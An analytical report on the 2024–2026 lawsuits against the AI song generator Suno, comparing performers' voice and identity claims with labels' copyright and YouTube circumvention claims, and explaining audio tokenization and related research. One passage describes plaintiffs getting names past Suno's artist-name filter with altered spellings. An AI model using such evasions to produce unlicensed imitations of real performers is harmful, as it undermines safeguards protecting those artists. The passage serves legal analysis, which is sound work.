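# Voice and identity claims compared with copyright claims in the lawsuits against Suno

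## Suno, the two kinds of right, and the lawsuits so far

Suno is a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that sells an AI system that generates songs. A user types a description of the music, optionally with lyrics, a genre or a mood, and within seconds the system returns two finished audio files, each with a cover image and a short description of its style. The company launched a test version in July 2023, at first through a channel on the chat service Discord, and has replaced the model several times since. The current model, v6, dates from September 2026.

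The lawsuits have forced Suno to describe its business on the record. In its answer to the record labels' complaint, filed on 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) admitted that more than 12 million users had generated music with its product. A free account allows ten songs a day for personal use only. Paid plans cost $8 a month for 500 songs or $24 for 2,000, the larger plan working out to little more than a cent a song. Subscribers also receive whatever rights Suno itself has in the results. Music Business Worldwide reports that the company passed 2 million paid subscribers by February 2026. In June it raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Its 2024 funding round raised $125 million.

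Suno trained its models on what it calls "tens of millions" of recordings, and it admits that it took audio from YouTube to do so. The lawsuits all concern that training or what it enables the models to do, but they differ in whose rights are at issue.

### Three rights in one recorded song

A recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody, harmony and lyrics) and one in the sound recording, which is a fixed performance of that composition. The performer, as a person, also has a right of publicity, which FindLaw describes as protection against unauthorised commercial use of someone's name, image, likeness, voice or other identifying features. In the United States, copyright is federal law, while the right of publicity comes from state law and its terms vary by state.

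Eminem's "Lose Yourself" shows how a song's composition, its recording and the performer's identity can belong to different parties. The composition belongs to Eight Mile Style, a music publisher. The recording came out on Interscope, a label of Universal Music Group. Eminem's name and voice are his own. A film studio that wants the original track on its soundtrack needs permission from the publisher and the label. An advertiser that hires an impressionist to rap a new jingle in Eminem's voice uses neither the composition nor the recording, so only Eminem might have a claim.

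The copyright in a composition is also separate from the copyright in a recording of it. US law lets anyone record a cover of a song under a compulsory licence, as *Copyright Laws Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* points out. The cover band pays the owner of the composition, who cannot refuse, and does not need permission from the label that released the original.

If a company copies "Lose Yourself" to train a model, and the model later produces a new song in a voice very like Eminem's, the label and publisher can complain about the copying and Eminem can complain about the voice. Jason Isbell and three other musicians rely on this division in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), arguing that many musicians sell the rights to their recordings but keep the right in their identity unless they license it separately. Suno contests the claims they build on this argument.

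Their suit also includes a claim under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which regulates the collection of bodily measurements, including voiceprints. The Act's protection is narrower than the right of publicity, but it also belongs to the person, regardless of who owns the song. Below, "identity claim" refers to both kinds of claim.

### Who has sued

For the first sixteen months, the American cases were about copyright. Labels owned by Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in June 2024, basing their claims only on their sound recordings, as the law firm Manatt noted in *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*. Warner settled in November 2025 and became a licensing partner, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*. Universal and Sony continued their lawsuit.

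The labels now have two cases against Suno. In 2024 they named 560 recordings as examples because, they say, Suno would not disclose its training data. Once they gained access to that data, they asked to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused on 18 August 2026 and suggested a separate, related suit. The labels filed one a month later over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The judge did let them add claims to the first case that Suno got past YouTube's technical protections, a separate wrong called circumvention. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests those claims may help the labels defeat Suno's fair use defence.

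Judge Saylor is also hearing the proposed class action that the musician Anthony Justice filed in June 2025 on behalf of independent artists. In August 2026 he allowed its claims of copying and circumvention to proceed. He dismissed a claim under Tennessee's consumer protection statute, but Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had conceded that pleading it was a mistake. The judge therefore did not need to decide Suno's argument that copyright law displaced the claim.

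A German court has gone further than any other in ruling against Suno. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued in Munich in January 2025. The regional court ruled largely in its favour on 31 July 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *GEMA v. Suno*. The court ordered Suno to stop using the works without consent and to pay damages, but the judgment is not yet final. Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, also has a copyright case pending against Suno.

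David Woulard and other independent musicians sued Suno in Chicago in October 2025, ten months before Isbell sued. The *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025) combines copyright claims with identity claims under the Illinois biometric and publicity statutes. Isbell's case is therefore the first identity suit against Suno without a copyright claim. The Illinois case has moved slowly. In January 2026, Suno (2026) asked the judge to dismiss or transfer it, arguing that she lacked jurisdiction over the company and that Illinois was the wrong venue. The motion does not address the merits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) still listed the case before the same judge on 28 May. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs avoided these objections by suing in Massachusetts, where Suno has its headquarters.

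Two more suits arrived in early November 2026, both in federal court in California, one over Elvis Presley and the other from a publisher that owns Eminem's compositions. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, analysed both complaints and found a claim over voice and likeness only in the Presley case. The plaintiffs in that case invoke a Tennessee statute that protects a person's voice, as So (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act*. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*, however, describes both suits as complaints about the artists' voice, image and likeness, and Klein (2026), in *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*, says the publisher accused Suno of stealing Eminem's voice. Hetzscholdt's reading is more likely, because Eminem is not the plaintiff and owning his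 compositions does not give the publisher ownership of his voice.

| Filed | Court | Plaintiffs | Type of claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2024 | Federal court, Massachusetts (1:24-cv-11611) | Universal, Sony and Warner labels | Copyright; circumvention added August 2026 | Warner settled November 2025; Universal and Sony continue; Suno answered the amended complaint on 1 September 2026 |
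| 21 January 2025 | Munich Regional Court I | GEMA | Copyright | Judgment of 31 July 2026 largely for GEMA; not final |
| 14 June 2025 | Federal court, Massachusetts (1:25-cv-11739) | Anthony Justice and other independent artists (proposed class) | Copyright; circumvention | Both claims survived a motion to dismiss in August 2026 |
| October 2025 | Federal court, Northern Illinois (1:25-cv-12684) | David Woulard and other independent musicians (proposed class) | Copyright and identity | Suno's motion on jurisdiction and venue filed January 2026; no reported ruling on the merits |
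| November 2025 | Denmark | Koda | Copyright | Pending |
| 31 August 2026 | Federal court, Massachusetts (1:26-cv-14005) | Jason Isbell and, since 24 November, 19 others (proposed class) | Identity only | Amended complaint awaits Suno's response |
| 18 September 2026 | Federal court, Massachusetts (1:26-cv-14275) | Universal and Sony labels | Copyright; circumvention | Pending before Judge Saylor |
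| Early November 2026 | Federal court, California | Elvis Presley Enterprises | Copyright and identity | Pending |
| Early November 2026 | Federal court, California | Eight Mile Style, Eminem's publisher | Copyright | Pending; publisher added 108 songs in late November |

Suno also faces smaller copyright cases. Poseidon Wave Media, the company behind the instrumental duo The American Dollar, sued in New York in May 2026. Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music have related suits in California over training. PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026) reports that they dropped Bright Data as a defendant on 19 October. Suno is now the only defendant in both suits.

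### Isbell v. Suno, from complaint to the order of 25 November

Isbell, a country and Americana songwriter, filed suit on 31 August with David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. Their 84-page complaint has 17 counts and draws on the publicity laws of fourteen states and Puerto Rico, as well as the Illinois biometric statute. The plaintiffs want to represent classes of musicians in the same position.

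Suno moved to dismiss on 3 November. One of its arguments was that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). Another concerned standing, the rule that plaintiffs may sue only over their own injuries. The four musicians live in Tennessee, Georgia, Texas and Florida, and Suno argued that they could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live or on behalf of dead artists.

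The plaintiffs responded on 24 November with an amended complaint that added sixteen plaintiffs, bringing the total to 20. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, counts living plaintiffs from ten more states among them. With the original four states, that makes fourteen, matching the number of states whose publicity laws the suit invokes. The heirs of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore also joined, evidently to meet the objection about dead artists. The best-known new plaintiffs are The Chicks. The amended complaint also challenges v6. Costa (2026), in *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*, considers this claim harder to make but more significant, because it concerns the product people are paying for today.

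On 25 November Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss, in Houghton's words, "in light of the new filing". The denial doesn't necessarily mean that she rejected Suno's arguments. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a plaintiff may amend a complaint once without the judge's permission within 21 days of receiving a motion to dismiss, and 24 November was the twenty-first day. An amended complaint replaces the original, so a motion against the original no longer applies, and judges routinely deny such motions as moot without weighing their arguments.

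Houghton nonetheless presents the order as a victory. He writes in his headline that the judge denied dismissal, and he closes by saying that with Kelley "keeping the case alive" name prompts are becoming a major legal liability for AI companies. The order isn't evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. Nothing in his account suggests that the judge considered free speech, standing or the reach of any state's publicity law, and Suno can raise all three again in a motion against the new complaint. Under the rules, Suno ordinarily has fourteen days to respond, which would make the deadline 8 December, though courts often grant more time.

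No court is reported to have ruled on the identity theory against Suno. In Justice's case, the plaintiffs quoted remarks by Suno's chief executive about the model's ability to replicate real artists' vocals. Judge Saylor counted the remarks in their favour in his August ruling, but only as support for a copyright claim.

The closest decision involves a different company, Lovo, which sells AI-generated voice-overs. Two voice actors sued it, alleging that it had cloned their voices, and in July 2025 a federal court in New York let their claims under the state's publicity statute go forward. The court dismissed the copyright claims over the cloned voices because, as Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains, the AI output consisted of new recordings that mimicked the originals without reproducing them. This split helps plaintiffs like Isbell only to a point, since the ruling came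 at the pleading stage, under one state's law, and the actors said that Lovo had copied their particular voices. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that a song, a description and a picture that merely evoke a musician can also take that musician's identity.

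## How a music model could learn a performer's voice and name

Isbell and his co-plaintiffs argue that Suno took their identities before any user entered a prompt. In their account, training stored each musician's way of singing or playing inside the model and tied it to the musician's name, which now works as a "retrieval key". Suno denies this. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that Suno released its song generator without a technical report, so outsiders can check little of either account. The plaintiffs concede in their *Class Action Complaint* that public information doesn't reveal Suno's exact steps. They reconstruct those steps from comparable systems, including EnCodec, an openly available audio compressor.

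### From recordings to tokens

The process they describe begins with a huge collection of recordings and their text labels, such as performer, album and genre. Suno admits to using the recordings. The plaintiffs allege that it also kept the performers' names attached to the audio, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for a fact they think is true but cannot yet prove.

Raw audio is too long for a model to learn from directly. A digital recording contains up to 48,000 measurements of air pressure per second. The research lab Kyutai trained a model on raw speech at a lower rate, 16,000 measurements per second, and the model could use only the previous 2,048 measurements, or 128 milliseconds, which is less than one word. According to Kyutai's *Neural audio codecs*, the voice it generated kept changing, no words were intelligible, and ten seconds of sound took half an hour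 to generate. Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman* that the company's founders first thought music would be too hard because sound, unlike text, does not come in discrete bits.

A neural codec turns sound into discrete tokens. Its encoder converts each short slice of sound into a list of numbers called a frame, and a quantizer replaces the frame with a few entries from fixed tables. Those entries are the tokens, which a decoder can turn back into sound. The plaintiffs say that this cuts 48,000 values a second to 150, though they acknowledge that the details of Suno's codec are not public. One piece of evidence connecting Suno to this kind of design is the readme for Bark, an open model that Suno released. The readme, which Ginev quotes in a post to a mailing list of the web-standards body W3C, describes a "GPT style architecture" and quantized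 audio from EnCodec. Suno's commercial models may work differently.

The plaintiffs say the quantizer's output contains a musician's "sonic fingerprint", so its method, residual vector quantization, matters to their case. Suppose the encoder describes a slice of a sung vowel with two numbers, 6.2 and 3.1, though real encoders use many more. The quantizer has three tables called codebooks, with four entries each. It picks the entry in the first codebook closest to those two numbers, subtracts it from them, and uses the next codebook to describe the remainder.

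| Stage | Left to describe | Codebook entries | Nearest entry | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.2, 3.1) | (0, 0), (6, 4), (4, 8), (9, 1) | (6, 4) | 2 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.9) | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 4 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0), (−0.2, 0), (0, 0.2), (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) | 1 |

The codec keeps only the tokens 2, 4, 1. To restore the slice, it adds up the three entries and gets (6.2, 3.0), which is off by 0.1 in one number. Twelve stored entries can describe 64 different points this way, and each further codebook makes the description finer. In general, for a frame $e$ and codebooks $C^{(1)}, C^{(2)}, \ldots$, the token $z^{(q)}$ and the remainder $r^{(q)}$ at stage $q$ are

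$$r^{(0)} = e, \qquad z^{(q)} = \arg\min_k \lVert r^{(q-1)} - C^{(q)}_k \rVert, \qquad r^{(q)} = r^{(q-1)} - C^{(q)}_{z^{(q)}}.$$

Modrzejewski and colleagues calculate how much MusicGen, an open music generator from Meta, compresses audio using EnCodec. The codec produces 50 frames a second and represents each with four tokens from codebooks of 2,048 entries. That makes 200 tokens a second, or 6,000 for a 30-second clip. The tokens take up 2,200 bits a second, compared with 512,000 for uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate.

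Four tokens therefore describe a fiftieth of a second. They must encode the singer's tone, or the decoder could not restore it, but they also encode the snare drum and the echo of the room. The codec is trained to reproduce its input accurately, which doesn't require names. The quantizer maps sounds to reference points, so the plaintiffs overstate the case when they write that its purpose is to "map musicians and their identifying attributes." They also assert that tokens can express only what was in the training set, which seems hard to reconcile with a feature they describe that lets Suno's users upload their own voices to influence the songs it generates. Whether tokens can count as voiceprints under Illinois law is a separate question.

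### From tokens to songs

The model can learn a performer's name in the next step, when a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns to predict the next audio token from the tokens before it and from text paired with the recording. Suppose the text for each of Isbell's recordings reads "Jason Isbell, Americana, acoustic guitar". Training then adjusts the model so that those words make tokens typical of his recordings more likely. Because his name appears only with his recordings, while the genre and the guitar also appear in thousands of other people's, the name comes to stand for whatever sets his recordings apart, above all his voice. If the text instead reads "Americana, male vocals, acoustic guitar", the model trains on the same audio, but no word in the text singles him out.

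The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that the text came either from the scraped metadata or from a separate AI product that generates descriptions from recordings. Their theory depends on which kind Suno used, because the AI-generated descriptions might not contain any names.

Suno has confirmed that it uses a transformer, and Shulman discussed the choice in Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025). How the rest of the system is arranged is less certain. *ACE-Step* (2025), a paper on an open music generator, describes Suno as "understood to" work in two rounds, first generating semantic tokens and then refining them into audio. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, semantic tokens typically keep pitch, lyrics and timing but drop timbre, the tone colour that distinguishes one voice from another. If Suno works like this, a name would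 have to influence the second round to produce a particular voice. The plaintiffs' account describes a single transformer and does not address this possibility.

To generate a song, the transformer takes the user's text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. At MusicGen's rate, a three-minute song would take 36,000 tokens. The decoder then turns the sequence into sound. The system does not look up any recording during this process. Because it draws tokens at random, the same prompt gives a different song each time.

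### What the plaintiffs typed and what came back

To show that a name can make the model imitate a performer's voice, the plaintiffs ran prompts containing only a musician's name. Isbell's name produced "Paper Bell", an Americana song in which they heard an imitation of his "clear male vocals and country twang", according to Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno For Violating Rights Of Publicity* (2026). Other demonstrations covered several versions of the model.

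| Name in the prompt | Model | Song title | Result, as the plaintiffs describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Calle | v5 | "Ed Calle" (two songs) | Latin jazz with a mambo pulse; cover image of a saxophone and palm trees |
| Buddy Guy | v5.5 | "Stone Blues in My Shoes" | Slow electric Chicago blues; vocals that evoke Guy's timbre, register and phrasing |
| Buddy Guy | v4.5 | "South Side Shuffle" | Raw electric Chicago blues with male vocals; image of a smoky stage |
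| Lonnie Rashid Lynn, Common's real name | v5.5 | "Lonnie Rashid Lynn" | Reflective hip-hop with soul in the background vocals |
| Chief Keef, in an altered spelling | v5 | "Back Door Bounce" | Harsh, bleak drill, the minimalist style of rap that Chief Keef popularised |

The last two rows are the most informative. Common and Chief Keef are both rappers from Chicago, so if Suno's system had only associated each name with Chicago rap, it would not have produced such different songs. Some part of Suno's product connected each name with the right kind of music.

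The plaintiffs present these songs as a sample, with dozens more on file with their lawyers, and do not claim that the songs copy any recording. They do not report how many names produced nothing recognisable, so readers cannot tell how reliably a name produces a recognisable result.

### The name filter

Suno has a filter that is supposed to keep artists' names out of prompts. The plaintiffs found that it let through some names spelled normally and others with altered spellings. An earlier version rejected recognised names and displayed a request to change the prompt. The version the plaintiffs tested replaces the name with genre tags and notifies the user. "Taylor Swift" becomes pop, country, country pop and synth-pop. In its November motion, Suno gave the example of "Duran Duran", which becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock", Klein reports. A company spokesperson said the current models,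 including v6, also convert names into general descriptions of musical characteristics, according to Houghton.

The plaintiffs treat the replacement message as an admission, arguing that Suno must recognise a musician to offer substitutes. Suno must recognise the name, but it could do so with a list that pairs names with genres and contains no audio.

In a statement that the plaintiffs quote, a Suno spokesperson also said "we intentionally do not use artist names as a category of training metadata". Read narrowly, this rules out a data field for the artist, but not names in free-text descriptions, in song titles or in lyrics, where rappers often name themselves. Suno may have meant to exclude those as well.

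### Do the demonstrations require a stored link?

The plaintiffs reason that "nothing but the name went in", so whatever identifies the musician in the result must come from Suno's design and training. That is a fair inference about the product as a whole, but it doesn't establish that the audio model has learned to connect a name with a voice. A name could shape a song in two other ways. The filter could replace it with genre tags, or a text model that had learned about the musician from written sources could write the title, lyrics and musical description and pass those on. The audio model would then receive "slow electric Chicago blues, raw male vocals" but not the name "Buddy Guy".

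Most of the results fit these explanations just as well. Any text model with access to a short biography of Calle could generate a prompt for Latin jazz with a saxophone. The contrast between Common and Chief Keef requires knowledge of who they are, but a text model could get that from music journalism. An altered spelling of Michael Jackson's name returned songs whose lyrics mention a glove and the moonwalk, with a white glove on the cover. This result points towards a text model, because a glove can't be heard on a recording. The plaintiffs emphasize a lyric in the Common song about "three names, one man", but a program that writes lyrics could produce that line from the prompt alone.

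A vocal resemblance would be better evidence than a shared genre tag, which describes thousands of singers. But "clear male vocals and country twang" describes many Americana singers besides Isbell. The claim about Buddy Guy is more specific, but it is the plaintiffs' own description, and they report no results from blind listening tests.

The plaintiffs' example of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe weakens their argument. Suno's filter replaced his name, but the plaintiffs still heard his bright, slightly nasal voice in the resulting song. If the replacement worked as Suno describes, genre tags alone produced that resemblance, and similar resemblances elsewhere prove little about a stored link between name and voice. If the name reached the audio model anyway, Suno's account of its filter is wrong. The song alone is not enough to determine which happened.

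The demonstrations show that Suno's product responds to musicians' names in ways that reflect who the musicians are, which may matter for the publicity claims regardless of how it does so. The further allegation that the model's weights store each performer's voice under the performer's name remains unproved.

### What researchers have found in other models

Experiments on open models suggest that the allegation is plausible. In *The Name-Free Gap*, Nagarajan and Dong (2025) tested whether an artist's name adds anything to a description, using a small version of MusicGen and two artists, the singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi. For each artist, they generated ten clips from a plain prompt, ten with the name added, and fifty with descriptive phrases in place of the name, using the same random seeds in every condition. They measured how close the clips came to fifteen excerpts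 of the artist's real recordings.

On the main measure, which compares whole sets of clips, names brought the music closest to the artist's, and descriptions had much of the same effect. But on one clip-by-clip measure for Eilish, the name did slightly worse than the plain prompt. The study had no human listeners, and it provides little evidence about voices because Modrzejewski and colleagues class MusicGen as an instrumental system. At most, it shows that a name can carry information about style that a few tags don't.

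A model can also encode an artist's identity without being given the name. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the open model ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, after disguising any mention of the artist's own name. They trained a simple classifier to guess the artist from the model's internal numbers. It was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 1% for chance and 8.5% for a classifier based only on which words appeared in the lyrics.

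Much less of this carried over into the generated audio. A similar classifier working from that audio identified the right artist 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. Genre does not explain the whole effect, because accuracy among twenty artists in the same genre ranged from 12.8% for pop to 20.8% for rock, compared with 5% by chance. The classifier may be using something other than the voice, however. Dense lyrics, for instance, could force a faster delivery in any voice.

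These results weaken Suno's position on one point, because leaving artists' names out of the metadata would not by itself prevent a model from learning what distinguishes one artist from another. The results don't show that typing an artist's name retrieves that artist's voice, because the researchers supplied each artist's real lyrics and no name.

Vohra and colleagues also found that a song can come closer to an original without coming closer to its singer. When they used a language model to add a musical description to the lyrics, a cover-recognition tool ranked the original recording in its top ten of 2,000 candidates 5.5% of the time, up from 2.2%. Identification of the artist fell slightly, to 10.1%. In informal listening, the songs with descriptions were more like the originals in music and structure, but often seemed to differ from the expected vocal timbre or even the singer's gender.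 These results suggest that testing for resemblance to a composition is a poor way to test for resemblance to a performance, and vice versa.

The same caution applies to research on memorization, in which a model reproduces part of its training data. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) reports an audit of a system that generates stems, the separate instrument or voice tracks of a mix. The researchers repeated the exact inputs that had accompanied tracks in training, because this was the setting most likely to produce copies. They found one reproduction of a recording whose owners the system had failed to credit, and none when they used tracks held back from training. Such a low count is reassuring about copied recordings but not about soundalikes, because a model can imitate a singer without copying anyone's recording.

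The closest evidence about singing voices in a commercial product concerns Udio, Suno's rival. In *The Artist is Present*, Coelho (2025) prompted Udio with descriptive tags and no names. Most of the songs did not sound like the singer Coelho had in mind, but Coelho judged the voice in several of them unmistakably similar. Coelho was the only judge and sometimes needed ten or fifteen attempts. If descriptions alone can occasionally produce a close match, one close match from a prompt that names the singer is weak evidence that the name was responsible.

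### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would compare name prompts with genre prompts and have listeners judge the songs without knowing which prompt produced them. For Isbell, researchers would generate a hundred songs from his name, a hundred from the description Suno returned for "Paper Bell" with any mention of him removed, and a hundred from the name of another male Americana singer of his generation. All three hundred would use the same newly written lyrics, because lyrics alone can identify an artist. The researchers would keep every song, including the failures.

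Listeners who know the genre would then hear short vocal passages and choose the singer from five similar candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. If they picked Isbell for 60% of the songs made from his name and 55% of those made from the description, the description would explain nearly all of the resemblance. If they picked him for only 25% of the songs made from the description, the name would add something about his voice that the description lacks.

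Software could provide a second measure. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on a singing model that lets the user explicitly set the singer's identity, reports a speaker-similarity score, which rates how alike two voices are. The score was 0.691 in the main results and 0.690 after the researchers swapped in unrelated recordings to change the vocal texture. A measure that changes little when the texture changes could help separate a singer's voice from the production around it.

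Even if prompting Suno with a performer's name produces a much closer match than prompting it with a description, the audio model may not have learned the name. A text model inside Suno could be turning the name into a better description than the one the researchers used. To rule this out, the researchers would need to see the text that reaches the audio model, which requires Suno's cooperation or a court order. Without that access, they could test the names of session musicians who appear on many recordings but about whom little has been written. A text model would have little information about these musicians, so a recognisable result would suggest something learned from the audio.

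The training data could provide more direct evidence, and the record labels have already obtained access to it in their case. If Isbell's suit reaches discovery, his lawyers can ask for the text that Suno paired with each recording and search it for their clients' names.

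## The copyright claims over training

Universal and Sony's main claim concerns the copies Suno made of their recordings to train its models. For that claim, they do not need to show that any Suno song sounds like one of their artists, so the uncertainty about names and voices in Isbell's case barely affects theirs. Their difficulty is that Suno claims fair use, which American judges have applied to AI training in conflicting ways.

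### Ownership and copying

A copyright owner has to prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied the work. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2026), UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment say they have registered every recording on their list that dates from after 15 February 1972. Older recordings had no federal protection until Congress passed a separate law in 2018, and the labels say they have filed the details that the Copyright Office requires for those. Suno answers that it does not know who owns the recordings, that some registrations are invalid and that some of the material is in the public domain. These objections could remove individual recordings from the case, but Suno would have to succeed against all 560 to end it.

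Independent musicians who own their recordings can bring the same claim. Anthony Justice holds his copyrights himself or through his own company, 5th Wheel Records. A performer who has sold the recordings to a label is in a weaker position.

The labels divide Suno's training into four steps: Suno downloads recordings and their accompanying text, cleans the files and puts them into standard formats, makes further copies as it encodes them, and feeds the result to the model. The US Copyright Office described AI training in similar terms in a May 2025 report. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Justice, 2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the steps needed to build such a dataset "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", the owner's exclusive right to make copies. According to the Office, developers copy the works again when they move the dataset to faster storage, and once more,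 briefly, when they feed the works to the model in batches. If the model memorises a work, its weights may also contain a copy.

The labels need only the first of these copies for their claim. They argue that Suno infringed "the moment it copied them to create its models", so nothing it does to the models afterwards can undo the infringement. If Suno had downloaded Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", trained a model on it and deleted the model without releasing any songs, Universal would still have the same claim, subject to the same defence, but a singer would have no soundalike to object to.

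For now, the labels use Suno's songs only as evidence of what Suno copied. They entered the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of its style, obtained 29 songs that they say resemble the recording, and concluded that Suno must have trained on it. In its first answer to the labels, Suno (2024) replied that Spotify carries hundreds of versions of the song. A model could have learned the tune from any of them, and the tune is part of the composition, which the labels apparently don't own.

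That answer works well for melody but less well for another of the labels' examples, a song that opened with the producer CashMoneyAP's audio signature even though the prompt hadn't mentioned the name. The model probably learned the signature from recordings that contain it, but the signature doesn't identify which ones.

### Suno's admissions and the leaked code

Suno has largely conceded the copying. In its 2024 answer to the labels' complaint, it wrote that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, and accepted that the labels' recordings were presumably among those files. It said it had respected paywalls and passwords.

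Suno first named a source in May 2025, when it told the labels, in reply to a written question, that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. In its answer of September 2026, Suno formally admitted using YT-DLP but did not mention YT-DL, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* points out. Suno repeated the admission in October when it responded to the labels' second suit, but denied that the downloading was unlawful, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

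In July 2026 a hacker who had broken into Suno gave some of its source code to the news site 404 Media. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* quotes comments in the code that list Suno's datasets and their lengths.

| Name in the code | Apparent source | Hours of audio | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
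| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 | 40% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 | 30% |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock music library | 62,117 | 16% |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 | 5% |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 | 5% |
| deezer | Deezer, a streaming service | 12,287 | 3% |
| Three smaller sets | Jamendo, Freesound and MuseScore | 4,239 | 1% |

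The total is 381,813 hours, or more than 43 years of audio. Another file counts 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. If those clips make up the 113,879 hours in the second row, they average 3.4 minutes each, which suggests that Suno copied whole songs. At that length, all the datasets together would hold about 6.7 million recordings, far fewer than the tens of millions Suno admits to. The comments therefore probably describe only part of what Suno trained on. RouteNote's *Suno hack reveals AI music training data scraped from YouTube* reports that Suno called the code outdated and no longer in use, and said it had trained on publicly available music files and related metadata.

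The leak probably adds little to the labels' case, since Suno had told them about YouTube fourteen months earlier, though Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* suggested that it might strengthen the case. The leak may help other plaintiffs more. Genius publishes lyrics, which are part of the composition and so fall outside the labels' claim. Isbell's theory requires that text accompanied the recordings. The word "tagged" in the name of the largest dataset and Suno's own mention of metadata both suggest that it did, but the published comments don't show whether the text included performers' names.

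### The rolling cipher

The labels have a separate claim about how Suno obtained the recordings. Each YouTube video has two addresses, one for the page that a viewer visits and a hidden one for the file that plays on that page. According to the labels, YouTube encrypts the hidden address with the rolling cipher, an algorithm that it changes from time to time, to stop people from downloading the file. Tools such as YT-DLP download the file anyway, a practice known as stream ripping.

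Section 1201 of the Copyright Act treats a digital lock differently depending on what it controls. If the lock controls access to a work, nobody may circumvent it without permission. If it only prevents copying, the law forbids trafficking in tools designed to defeat it but does not forbid defeating it. The distinction leaves room for fair use. Someone with lawful access to a film may be entitled to copy a scene for a review, so Congress left that copying to ordinary copyright law.

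Suno argues that the rolling cipher is a copy control, because anyone can listen to the songs on YouTube for free. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Suno accused the labels of conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them. If Suno is right, section 1201 does not forbid what it did, and the labels have only their infringement claims.

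Judge Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, declined to reject the claim on that ground. He compared YouTube with the DVDs in an earlier case, where VidAngel had used third-party software to decrypt film discs. VidAngel argued that the encryption was not an access control because an ordinary licensed player could also have decrypted the discs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed because the studios had authorised viewing only through such players. Saylor reasoned that the encryption would still control access even if the studios gave away a player with every disc. By the same logic, the fact that YouTube is free does not prove that its recordings have no access control.

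Suno relied instead on a case about Lexmark printers. Lexmark used an authentication sequence to block rival toner cartridges, and argued that the sequence also controlled access to the printer's software. But anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. The Sixth Circuit compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front. Saylor found that the comparison did not fit the facts alleged, since nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings except through YouTube's player. He also thought it reasonable to infer that the player has to decrypt the hidden address.

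That inference still needs proof. If YouTube's player can play a video for an ordinary viewer without getting through the cipher, Suno has a strong argument under *Lexmark* that the cipher does not control access. The parties also have to establish how YT-DL and YT-DLP work. One court held that a company that logged in with someone else's password had not circumvented anything, because the password gave access in the usual way. Suno could argue the same if the tools use a key that YouTube issues, but not if they bypass the cipher. Saylor acknowledged that the tools might fall somewhere between the two.

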